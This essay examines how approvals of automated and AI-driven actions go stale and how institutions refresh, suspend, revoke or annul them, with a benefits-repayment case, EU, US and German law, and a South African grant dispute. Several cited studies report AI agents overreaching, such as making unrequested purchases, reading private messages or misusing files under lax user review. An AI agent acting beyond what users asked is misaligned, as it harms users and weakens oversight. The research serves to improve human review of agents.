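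The EU AI Act's test for a "substantial modification" applies to high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A change meets the test if the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, which for benefits systems the provider carries out itself, without an outside body. A public authority that substantially modifies a purchased system takes on the provider's duties, even if it thought it was only adjusting settings.

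These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The definition covers only changes to the system. If new claimants arrive or the economy changes, Article 43(4) does not require a new assessment, even if accuracy has fallen sharply, because nobody has modified the system. The Act deals with such cases through monitoring after release and separate duties to stop or recall a system.

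Device makers normally need a new clearance or approval from the FDA before they sell a version with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The earlier version can stay on the market while the FDA decides. Makers who retrain their software every few months would have to apply repeatedly, so the FDA has approved some changes before they are made.

### Approving changes in advance

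A manufacturer can attach a "predetermined change control plan" to its first application. The plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025): the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a further application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes this as particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

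Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows it to release versions retrained on scans from more hospitals, as long as they still find at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set. A version that also flags tumours is outside the plan, however well it performs. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

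The EU has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. FedRAMP's exemption for routine changes has much the same effect, though FedRAMP defines the exempt class for all providers.

An advance approval of this sort is a standing approval whose "actions" are changes to the system. It lets reviewers examine a test procedure carefully once, instead of reviewing a dozen similar applications that they might only skim. It also removes the motive that Houser described for putting off upgrades or calling them insignificant.

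Many small changes, each permitted on its own, can add up to a system that nobody approved. Suppose a benefits agency may release any new version whose decisions differ from the previous version's in at most 1% of cases. After twenty releases, each within that limit, the decisions could differ from the approved version's in up to 20% of cases.

An approver who signs a 1% limit is probably not thinking of 20%, so accepting the rule does not necessarily mean accepting all this.

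The obvious fix is to compare each release with the version the approver reviewed. In the example, this keeps the total difference within 1%. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA tells manufacturers to use the last cleared device as the comparison and to consider the cumulative effect of changes since then. Manufacturers are also supposed to assess the modifications in a change control plan both individually and together. FedRAMP's notification rules have no test of combined effect. Providers must keep records of how they classified potentially significant changes, and FedRAMP can request these records, so an investigator could add the changes up, but the rules do not require this.

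Testing each change separately against the approved version can miss problems that arise when changes interact. Suppose an agency has permission to retrain its model and, separately, to extend the scheme to new districts. It tests the retrained model in the old districts and the old model in the new ones, and both do well. But it has not tested the retrained model in the new districts, which is the system it will run. Five optional changes allow 32 possible systems, and ten allow 1,024, so a reviewer cannot examine them all beforehand. The agency can, however, test the combination it is about to release against the approved version.

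That test requires a release, and an agent that revises its own memory and skills all day has no obvious point at which to run it. For such agents, and probably for advance approvals in general, the practical safeguard is to have the permission to make changes expire on a set date unless someone reviews the whole system again.

### How long to wait between reviews

An institution that schedules reviews by date has to choose the interval between them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests reviewing impact assessments more often for systems that handle high volumes or affect many clients, systems whose environment changes quickly, and systems with an impact level of III or IV. An institution can put these factors into a simple model.

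The following is an illustration with invented figures. A review costs c. Changes that invalidate the approval, and that no other trigger catches, arrive at a rate r. Each does harm h per day until the next review. With T days between reviews, a change that arrives at a random moment waits T/2 days on average, so the average cost per day is

> c/T + r·h·T/2

with r counted per day. The first term shrinks as reviews become rarer and the second grows. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

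> T = √(2c / (r·h))

If c is 10,000 euros, r is 2 changes a year (2/365 per day) and h is 500 euros, then T is the square root of 7,300, or about 85 days.

| Days between reviews | Reviews, euros per year | Harm, euros per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 121,700 | 15,000 | 136,700 |
| 85 | 42,900 | 42,500 | 85,400 |
| 180 | 20,300 | 90,000 | 110,300 |
| 365 | 10,000 | 182,500 | 192,500 |

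Reviewing every 60 or 120 days instead of every 85 raises the total by only about 6%, but a yearly review, which many institutions would choose by habit, more than doubles it. Because of the square root, a system that does four times the harm needs reviews only twice as often.

The same budget should include false alarms. If each one triggers a full review, the weekly drift test above adds about 26,000 euros a year. The test may still pay for itself, because real changes that it catches early don't have to wait for the next scheduled review. If the test and a good list of events halved r, the best interval between reviews would lengthen to about 121 days.

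The model assumes that changes arrive at a steady rate, that each does the same harm every day from the start, and that a review finds every one and ends the harm at once. These assumptions fail in ways that mostly argue for earlier reviews:

- **Reviews miss things.** If each review finds only half of the invalidating changes, the average wait is three times as long and the best interval drops to about 49 days.
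- **Changes cluster.** New benefit rules often start on 1 January. A review in the second week of January is then worth more than one in December, and an evenly spaced calendar is the wrong tool.
- **Harm grows or becomes permanent.** A wrong deduction of 30 euros may be a nuisance in the first month and lead to unpaid rent by the third. A later review cannot undo what has already passed its commit point.

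Setting h is also difficult because the agency pays for the reviews while claimants bear most of the harm. An agency that counted only a quarter of the harm, perhaps the part that returns to it as complaints and appeals, would arrive at 171 days and leave claimants exposed for twice as long, even with correct arithmetic. Someone who does not pay for the reviews should probably set h, or at least check it.

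### The repayment batch on 20 March

If the benefits agency had used the 85-day interval from its approval on 1 March, the first review would fall on 25 May, almost two months after deductions begin. The interval suits a system that runs for years, but a batch that finishes in a month needs a review date set relative to its commit point, such as the day before the payment file locks.

An event trigger for new versions of the income data would have fired on 20 March. It would have needed a notice from the tax office and a record at the agency of which approvals rest on version 7, and either could easily be missing. Without the record, the notice might go to a database team that installs version 8 without knowing that 1,000 deductions are waiting elsewhere.

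Probably none of the four official tests would have helped. The software, its purpose, its security and the group of claimants are the same as on 1 March. Those tests cover approvals of whole systems. The Treasury Board of Canada separately requires departments to validate that the data a system uses is accurate and up to date, but that requirement does not specify who must reopen a batch that somebody has already approved.

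Whether a threshold would trigger a review depends on what the agency measures. Complaints and appeals would not trigger one on 20 March, because claimants who have just received their letters may not yet know that anything is wrong, and no money has left their accounts. A limit on changed inputs would work much better. Version 8 alters 14% of the records behind the batch, so a rule requiring review above 5% would trigger one as soon as a program compared the two versions. A weekly comparison might not run until 27 March, the day before the file locks.

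The agency would therefore do best to use the event trigger and also compare versions on a fixed date, in case the tax office's notice doesn't arrive. That date should leave enough time to recalculate 140 cases and send the results to the payments service before 28 March, so it can't be the last afternoon before the deadline.

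## Refreshing an approval

Refreshing an approval means deciding again, on current facts, whether it should continue. In the repayment batch, an official with authority would look at version 8 of the income data before 28 March and decide which of the 1,000 deductions may still go ahead. The official may reach the same conclusion as on 1 March for most of them, but would base it on incomes that are correct now.

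### Renewal, amendment and refresh tokens

A renewal gives an approval a later end date. The approver can grant it without checking the facts the approval relies on, so a new signature and a later date on a file don't prove that anyone checked them. An amendment changes which actions, targets or amounts the approval covers. For example, an eBay seller might raise the limit for automatic refunds from 50 to 80 euros. An approver can renew and amend an approval with one signature.

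People also change approvals without meaning to. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 AI agent products as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask the user for approval while the agent works. A user who answers "always allow" to dismiss one prompt has given a standing approval. Wang and colleagues point out that these clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that the products have no principled way to narrow it again. A regular refresh could provide one by letting an approver look at the current facts and reduce the scope.

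Refreshing an approval is different from using a "refresh token" in OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use a person's account with another. The program receives an access token that expires after a short time, often an hour. It then sends its refresh token to a server and gets a new access token, usually without the user doing anything. The server refuses if the user has revoked access, but nobody considers whether the reason for granting access still holds, so the renewal is in effect automatic. If a user connected a travel app to her calendar for one trip in May, the app may still be getting new tokens in November.

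An approval is harder to classify when the reviewer clicks "approve" without reading the file. The payments service will treat the click like any careful decision, and it may well bind the institution. But nobody has decided anything about the current facts, so it is at most a renewal. The record looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the file, which might seem to make the definition useless, but an institution can at least measure how its reviewers behave. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. This gives a catch rate for each reviewer, though it can't establish whether she read a particular file.

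If the tax office corrects a claimant's income by 200 euros and the recalculated deduction is the same, an official who reviews the result and confirms the deduction is refreshing the approval. Shajari's design for AI agents has two separate counters for such cases. The "authority epoch" advances only when the agent's general authority changes, so a re-evaluation with the same result does not advance it. The "basis version" can advance when approvals of single actions need another review because their basis has changed. An agent that holds such an approval from an older basis version can request a new decision on the current basis.

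The trickiest case is a new approver who inherits an old file. Suppose she takes over on 20 March, reads everything her predecessor read, agrees with every step and signs, but doesn't know about version 8 of the data. She hasn't refreshed the approval, because her decision, though thorough and her own, rests on outdated facts. If she had read only a comparison of the two data versions and decided what to do about the 140 changed records, she would have refreshed everything that depends on those incomes.

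### What a refresh has to do

The reviewer has to find out which premises have changed, re-examine the conclusions that depend on them and keep the remaining conclusions. She then records the approval's new basis and end date. During the review, everyone who might act on the old approval needs to know whether they may still use it.

Working out what a change affects can be hard, because an action's effects and the permission for it may depend on different facts. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a non-peer-reviewed company preprint, gives the example of a support agent that refunds a customer $73 and notifies an internal helpdesk. Company policy allows refunds of up to $80.

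| Change after the approval | Must someone work out the effects again? | May the action go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The refund becomes $50 | Yes | Possibly, if the permission covers smaller sums |
| The notification would go outside the company | Yes | No, the permission never covered that destination |
| The company lowers the limit to $40 | No | No, $73 is now too much |
| The company replaces the program that runs the workflow | Perhaps not | Only if the original permission allowed a replacement |

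After the company lowers the limit, the analysis of what the refund would do is still accurate, but the refund must not go ahead. A reviewer who checked only whether the action had changed would approve it. In Wang's design, the system can reuse an earlier analysis if the facts behind it haven't changed, but it always rechecks whether the permission is still in force and the budget is sufficient.

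The record of a refreshed approval has to show which version of the facts the reviewer used. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for agents that write software, treats each human approval as a receipt that the system can use once. The receipt lists the approver, action, target, version, scope and time. Approval of one version of a plan doesn't cover the next version, and permission to run something in a test environment doesn't cover the live one. If someone changes the code, the old receipt stops working even when the request looks the same on screen. Adding a new entry after a refresh is better than overwriting the old one, because an appeal body may later want to know what the official knew at the time of the earlier approval.

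The new end date should reflect how close the approval is to becoming wrong, and age alone is a poor guide to that. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) simulated five self-adjusting computer systems, including a sensor network and a program that distributes jobs. A checking program approved actions and later tested them again under newer conditions. After eight simulation steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the correct approvals had become wrong, depending on the system. A related test also counted outdated refusals. In two systems, the rate of outdated decisions was near 48% after one step and hardly changed after that. In another, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

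Shraga and colleagues therefore estimate the life of each approval from two measurements:

> life of the approval ≈ distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

For example, if a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, currently loses 4%, and the figure has been moving by about 1 percentage point per step, the approval should last about six steps. With this rule, at most 1.8% of the approvals that passed had become wrong after eight steps. However, the rule also excludes some approvals that would have stayed correct, and it doesn't account for sudden jumps. A benefits office could apply the same idea without a formula by setting an earlier end date for a decision about someone whose income is 5 euros below a threshold than for one about someone 500 euros below it.

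**Using the old approval in the meantime.** *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test case in which an AI agent's action needs approval again. The action stays blocked until the new approval arrives, and the system then checks it from the beginning instead of releasing it. This makes sense because other facts may have changed during the wait. If the system is only waiting for missing evidence, it must hold the action and record what would restart it, the deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes.

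Blocking everything isn't always necessary. The agency can leave the deductions with the payments service while it reviews them, because none can take effect before 28 March. The 300 letters in the print contractor's queue are more urgent, since the contractor might post them tomorrow. The agency should therefore give separate instructions for the letters and the deductions.

### Reviewing the changes or reviewing everything

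A reviewer can check only what has changed or go through the whole approval again. In the repayment batch, a review of the changes covers 140 records and a full review covers 1,000. If each record takes a caseworker ten minutes, the first takes about 23 hours and the second about 167. The full review would take one caseworker 21 working days, but the agency has eight calendar days.

The saving is much smaller when a program does the reviewing. Wang compared a program that rechecked everything with one that reused the parts of its earlier analysis that still applied. Reuse lowered the total cost by 3.49% in a JavaScript version and 1.79% in a Python version. The experiment repeated 144 scripted inputs, and for five of twelve groups of inputs in each language, the result was compatible with no saving. For a task of this kind, working out which parts of the earlier analysis still apply is hardly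 worth the effort.

The agency's software can recalculate all 1,000 deductions from version 8, and caseworkers can then read only the 140 cases with changed incomes. The other 860 results should match those of 1 March. If any differ, something besides the income data has changed, perhaps a table of rates or the software itself. The agency would have missed this if it had recalculated only the 140.

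Reviewing only the changes leaves any mistake in the original approval in place. If the official overlooked in March that some claimants had already repaid, comparing two versions of the income data won't reveal it. Reading a random sample of the unchanged cases gives some protection. If 43 of the 860 cases (5%) contain such a mistake, a sample of 50 has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If only nine do, the chance is about 42%. The sample helps only if the caseworker recognises the mistake on seeing it.

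A full review is worth the effort when the changed premise affects every case, as with a new law on overpayments, or when nobody recorded what the first approval relied on. It also makes sense after several consecutive reviews that covered only changes, because each relies on the previous one's conclusions.

Suppose the agency recalculates the 140 changed cases and gets these results:

| Result under version 8 | Claimants | What the agency has to do |
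|---|---|---|
| The same sum | 90 | Confirm the deduction on the new basis |
| A lower sum | 30 | Amend the approval |
| A higher sum | 12 | Amend the approval |
| Nothing owed | 8 | End the approval of the deduction |

In total, 950 deductions, including the 860 unchanged cases, can continue as they are in the payments service. The new record should give version 8 as their basis and 28 March as the end date, so that an approval that misses this payment file is not applied to the next one without another review.

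A lower deduction needs an amendment even though the claimant benefits from it, because the approval of 1 March sets an exact sum for each person. If the agency had approved deductions of "up to" that sum, the approval would have covered the lower one.

Most claimants in the 42 amended cases have probably already received a letter with the old sum. If the agency's rules require correct notice before a deduction, that letter no longer meets the requirement, and the agency might have to wait until May to deduct anything.

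### What happens when people approve repeatedly

Refreshing an approval is useful only if the reviewer actually reconsiders it, and people may stop doing so when they receive too many requests. The user studies below are indirect evidence because they all concern new requests, not approvals that had gone stale.

The best evidence of a change over time comes from people who review computer code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes proposed by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later part. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

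Approval rates for human-written code fell in the same repositories over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during this period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. If the agents' code improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved. The fall in comments makes careless reviewing more plausible, although better code would also attract fewer comments.

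For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. People may well underreport this behaviour. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference. If a program extends a permission because the user has always clicked "yes", the standing approval may reflect the user's tiredness.

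Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an AI assistant better if they decide in advance what it may do. In the experiment, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining 35 people first wrote a rule for each of four categories (spending, sending, deleting and private data), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

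The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions until the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

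Participants who decided on every action received 18 requests each and approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Participants with rules received about 11 requests each and approved 66.8% of the overreaching ones that reached them. If approval fatigue explained the difference, we would expect the group with more requests to have approved more. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already taken precautions, but the experiment can't show why they approved more. It lasted about eleven minutes and nothing real was at stake, so it couldn't detect a habit that forms over months. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar for the original participants alone.

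In this experiment, an action counts as "overreach" if nobody had requested it, even if someone wanted it. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved the call. Some of these approvals may have been sensible.

What the reviewer sees seems to matter a good deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 unpaid volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which were malicious. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem. Each of four groups of 20 used a different screen:

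| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and the full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The gap between the last two screens could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers who expect half of all requests to be malicious are probably also more alert than an official whose last fifty files were in order. Still, the results suggest that a request to refresh an approval should show the original approval and the changed facts side by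 side, because a prompt like "Approve batch again?" gives an official almost no information to base a decision on.

Poor prompts also appear in reports from real use. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest involved security weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (in some cases, both applied). For example, a user may have to decide whether to run a setup script without seeing its contents. People don't publish reports when a prompt works, so we can't tell from these counts how often review fails.

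### Frequent refresh and careless approval

The argument for frequent refresh is that each review is another chance to notice that the facts have changed. The argument against it is that every unnecessary request teaches people that they can safely approve without reading. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, found that they objected to questions about steps they had already approved, but not to approval itself. One user was content to keep a single rule that nothing is sent without a human's approval.

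Both arguments can be right, and which one matters more depends on how fast attention falls as requests increase. The earlier model of review intervals can show this. If reviews take place every T days and each has only a probability p of catching a stale approval, every miss adds T days to the average wait of T/2, so the approval survives for

> T × (1/p − 1/2) days

on average. A monthly review that catches 90% of stale approvals leaves them in place for about 18 days. A weekly review does better than that as long as it catches more than about 32%. If reviewers become so careless that they catch only 20%, stale approvals last almost 32 days, and the agency has spent four times as many reviews on a worse result.

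On these figures, frequent refresh can remain effective even when reviewers are quite careless. But the formula assumes that each review is a new chance to catch a problem, whereas someone who skims the same file every week will probably overlook the same thing each time. The formula also ignores the effect on the reviewer's other work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how reviewers tire as their load grows, but its curve comes from a simulation, and the paper leaves a study with real reviewers to future work.

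The case for frequent refresh is much stronger when requests follow real changes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected. An official who receives a request only when incomes have changed, and who sees which deductions this affects, has a reason to read it, while one who receives the same form every Monday soon learns that it rarely matters. This is an inference from studies of new requests, but an agency could test it on its own staff by planting a few wrong records in both scheduled reviews and those prompted by changes, then comparing how many reviewers catch.

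## Revocation, suspension and annulment

A refresh can end with a refusal. Eight claimants in the repayment batch turn out to owe nothing under version 8 of the income data, so the agency must end its approval of their deductions. It must also decide whether the approval ends on the day of the new decision or was invalid from 1 March. A claimant who paid as soon as her letter arrived can expect her money back if the approval was invalid from 1 March, but not necessarily if it ends on the day of the new decision.

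### Four ways for an approval to stop working

An approval expires automatically when its end date passes. A suspension temporarily stops the use of an approval and can be lifted. Withdrawal ends an approval before its end date and has two forms. Revocation applies only from the time it takes effect and leaves earlier actions valid, while annulment treats the approval as invalid from the start.

| | Expiry | Suspension | Revocation | Annulment |
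|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | The end date passes | Someone doubts a premise | A premise has stopped being true, or the approver has changed their mind | The approval was defective when the approver gave it |
| Who may act | Nobody needs to | The approver and anyone with delegated power to suspend, possibly a program | The approver or a superior | The approver, a superior or a court |
| Earlier actions | Stay valid | Stay valid | Stay valid | Lose their basis, and someone may have to undo them |
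| Pending actions | Must not commit after the end date | Wait | Must not commit | Must not commit |
| Can the approval return? | Yes, through a renewal | Yes, when someone lifts the suspension | Normally only as a new approval | Normally only as a new approval |

The "normally" in the last row is there because a withdrawal can itself be a mistake. The German article *Kann der Widerruf eines Verwaltungsaktes widerrufen werden* (roughly, "Can an authority revoke a revocation?") describes a pension insurer that accepted a certain period as counting towards an employee's pension, withdrew this decision as unlawful, and then found that the decision had been lawful. German law lets the insurer withdraw its withdrawal. According to lecture slides from Universität Bamberg (2008), the first decision then takes effect again and counts as never having ended. Someone still has to carry out whatever the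 insurer refused to do in between.

The clearest legal example of revocation is the withdrawal of consent to the use of personal data. Under Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw their consent at any time, but earlier use of the data based on that consent remains lawful. Suppose a shopper lets a retailer's software analyse her purchases to choose offers for her, then withdraws her consent on 1 June. The analysis in May remains lawful, but from June the retailer needs another legal ground to continue. If it has none, she can also have it erase the data under Article 17, even though it used the data lawfully before June.

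### Decisions that were wrong and decisions that became wrong

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has separate rules for decisions that were unlawful when the authority made them (section 48) and those that were lawful (section 49). The English translation in the archive of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, uses "withdrawal" for the first and "revocation" for the second. These terms do not quite match the definitions above, because an authority can withdraw an unlawful decision either retroactively or only for the future. It can do so even after the deadline for challenging the decision has passed, as the Bavarian version in Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 48 Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen Verwaltungsakts* also provides. An authority can generally revoke a lawful decision only for the future, though Markard notes an exception in section 49(3) in *Aufhebung von Verwaltungsakten, §§ 48 ff. VwGO*, a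 chart for law students.

Suppose a town grants a bakery 20,000 euros towards an oven and then discovers that the bakery never qualified. If the bakery gave correct information and has spent the money, the town usually cannot take it back, because section 48 protects people who relied in good faith on a money benefit. If the bakery lied in its application, it has no such protection, and the town will normally withdraw the grant with effect from the start. If the bakery did qualify but bought a delivery van instead, the grant was lawful, but the exception applies and the town can revoke it for the past as well.

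A decision that was right at first generally stays lawful when the facts change later. For a benefit, section 49 then allows revocation if the new facts would entitle the authority to refuse the benefit and the public interest would otherwise be at risk. The authority has to compensate people whose reliance deserves protection. It also has only one year to act after learning of the relevant facts, but German courts start that year only when the authority has investigated everything that bears on the withdrawal, which makes the deadline weaker than it looks. (Social benefits come under separate provisions of Germany's Social Code, which generally oblige an office to correct a wrongful refusal for the past too.)

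These rules are needed because a German decision stays in force until someone ends it. A teaching case from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) treats both sections as exceptions to finality, since even an unlawful decision becomes final unless it is void. This seems to contradict the argument from failed premises, which holds that an approval lapses by itself as soon as a premise fails.

I think the contradiction mostly disappears once we separate the two things that the benefits agency did on 1 March.

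The approval governs what the agency's own staff and contractors may do, and they can safely stop when a premise fails. The decision in each letter sets what a claimant owes, and people need to be able to rely on such decisions without repeatedly rechecking the facts. The agency therefore has to end the eight decisions formally. If it only deletes the eight deductions from the payment file, the decisions still exist, and another office could try to collect the debts next year.

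### Two European drafts

The EU has no equivalent general law for its own institutions. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation and Administrative Law* (2023) repeated a request for such a law that Parliament first made in 2013. The two existing drafts are ReNEUAL's *Book III* (2014), published by legal scholars in the Research Network on EU Administrative Law, and a proposal adopted by the European Parliament (2016). Both distinguish decisions that burden a person from decisions that benefit them.

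| Decision | ReNEUAL | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful burden | The authority may withdraw it, for the past | The authority must withdraw it, for the past |
| Lawful burden | The authority may withdraw it, for the future | The authority must withdraw it if its reasons no longer exist, for the future |
| Unlawful benefit | The authority may withdraw it after weighing the person's reliance | The authority must withdraw it, but not for the past against someone who objects and could legitimately think it lawful |
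| Lawful benefit | The authority may withdraw it only if a special law allows it, the person has broken an obligation, or serious harm would follow | The authority may withdraw it if its reasons no longer exist |

The drafts differ most on outdated approvals. "Its reasons no longer exist" means nearly the same as a premise having failed. Under Parliament's draft, the authority must then end a burden and may end a benefit. Under ReNEUAL's rules, a failed premise is not enough to end a lawful benefit. German law falls between the two because the public interest also matters.

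ReNEUAL leaves the withdrawal of even unlawful burdens to the authority's discretion because, if authorities had to withdraw all of them, the deadlines for going to court would become pointless. This argument is fair for single decisions but weaker for automated ones. One software error can produce a thousand identical unlawful decisions, and many of the recipients will miss the deadline without suspecting a mistake. The agency can find all of these decisions with one database query, so Parliament's rule that authorities must withdraw unlawful burdens seems better for automated decisions.

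Under ReNEUAL, an authority considering whether to withdraw a decision that benefits a person should weigh how obvious the illegality was, whether the person caused it with false or incomplete information, and whether they made investments they cannot reverse. A retroactive withdrawal must also come within a reasonable time.

### Withdrawing and recalling AI systems

The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly. Under Article 3(17), it means preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. If a supplier withdraws its benefits software, new agencies can't buy it, but agencies that already have it can go on using it. A "recall", under Article 3(16), means getting the system back from the organisations that use it (the "deployers"), taking it out of service or disabling it. An official who hears that a supplier has "withdrawn" its software therefore needs to ask which meaning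 applies.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform those who distribute and use it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither duty applies to benefits systems yet.

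Neither article settles what happens to decisions the system has already made. An agency that suspends its software still has to determine under administrative law whether those decisions stand.

### When others may still rely on an agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes US private law on acting under someone else's authority. The person who gives the authority (the "principal") can generally revoke it at any time, even after promising not to, but may have to pay damages for breaking the promise. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, a buyer told to order lobsters for a restaurant should stop if the restaurant burns down, even if the owner hasn't called. This test is nearly the same as the one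 for unwritten premises, which asks whether the approver would have wanted to decide again.

But the principal can still be bound by what the agent does after the authority ends. Suppose the owner dismisses the buyer and doesn't tell the fishmonger, who has taken the buyer's orders for years. If the buyer places another order, the fishmonger can probably still hold the restaurant to it. The agent keeps "apparent authority" until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the real authority continues.

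The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so these rules cover AI agents only by analogy. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic model of AI agents that work inside users' accounts, defines the user's right to include revocability. The user must be able to end the agent's access, and an agent that continues after revocation is not protected from exclusion by the platform. This rule covers the user, the agent's provider and the platform, but not third parties. A shop that accepts an order from the agent an hour after revocation is in the same position as the fishmonger, and might well have a claim against the user if it had no warning.

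### Choosing between them

What the approver should do depends on what she knows and on what could happen while she finds out more:

- If a premise is in doubt and waiting does little harm, she should refresh the approval.
- If a premise is in doubt and the next action cannot be undone, she should suspend it.
- If she knows that a premise has become false, she should revoke it from now on.
- If the approval was defective from the start, she should annul it.

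On 20 March, the agency knows only that version 8 exists. It should suspend the 300 letters at the print contractor at once, because nobody can recall a posted letter. A refresh is enough for the deductions. When the comparison has identified the 140 changed records, the agency can release the letters to everyone else. If some of the 140 cases are still unfinished on 27 March, the agency should suspend the deductions in those cases, because refunding a wrong deduction in May would not undo a missed rent payment in April.

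For the eight claimants who owe nothing, the choice between annulment and revocation depends on when the decision became wrong. If version 7 already had the wrong income on 1 March, the debt never existed. The agency should then annul the decision and return anything the claimant has paid, even though the official handled the available data correctly. If the decision was right on 1 March and something ended the debt on 10 March, revocation is enough. The two cases may look identical when data versions are compared, so the agency needs the date from which each new income applies.

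The 42 claimants whose sums change need a partial withdrawal and a new figure. This is easy to justify for the 30 who owe less. The 12 who owe more have a stronger case for keeping the sum in their letter, at least if they gave correct information and have already planned their spending around it.

### South Africa's relief grant

A withdrawal can also be suspended while the approval continues. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays 370 rand (23 US dollars) a month. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the results of automated checks as final. Software verified applicants' incomes through their bank accounts and government databases. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. The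 databases were outdated and full of errors, so they probably listed some unemployed people as employed.

The number of people receiving the grant fell from about 16 million at first to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at 18.3 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process. The totals don't separate the effect of the automated checks from that of the online-only form, which shut out people without a phone or internet access.

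The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the civil society movement #PayTheGrants began a court case in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including the ones authorising the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and as of August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case.

Under section 18 of South Africa's Superior Courts Act, an appeal normally suspends the ruling. A court can order otherwise in exceptional circumstances if the party asking for the order proves that it will suffer irreparable harm without it and that the other side will not suffer such harm with it. Gaffley mentions no such order. Unless a court has made one, the government can keep using the checks until the appeal ends.

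The suspension here applies to the court's annulment, so it keeps the approval in force instead of halting it. An eligible person whom the checks refused every month from February 2025 to August 2026 would have missed 19 payments, or 7,030 rand. The argument for the suspension is that if the ruling applied at once and the government then won, the state would have paid grants that it could hardly recover from people with no income. That argument also makes the second half of the test hard for claimants to meet. A standing approval can therefore continue for at least 19 months after a court has found it invalid, and the people who lose money as a result are those who can least afford it.

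### Should stopping be easier than starting?

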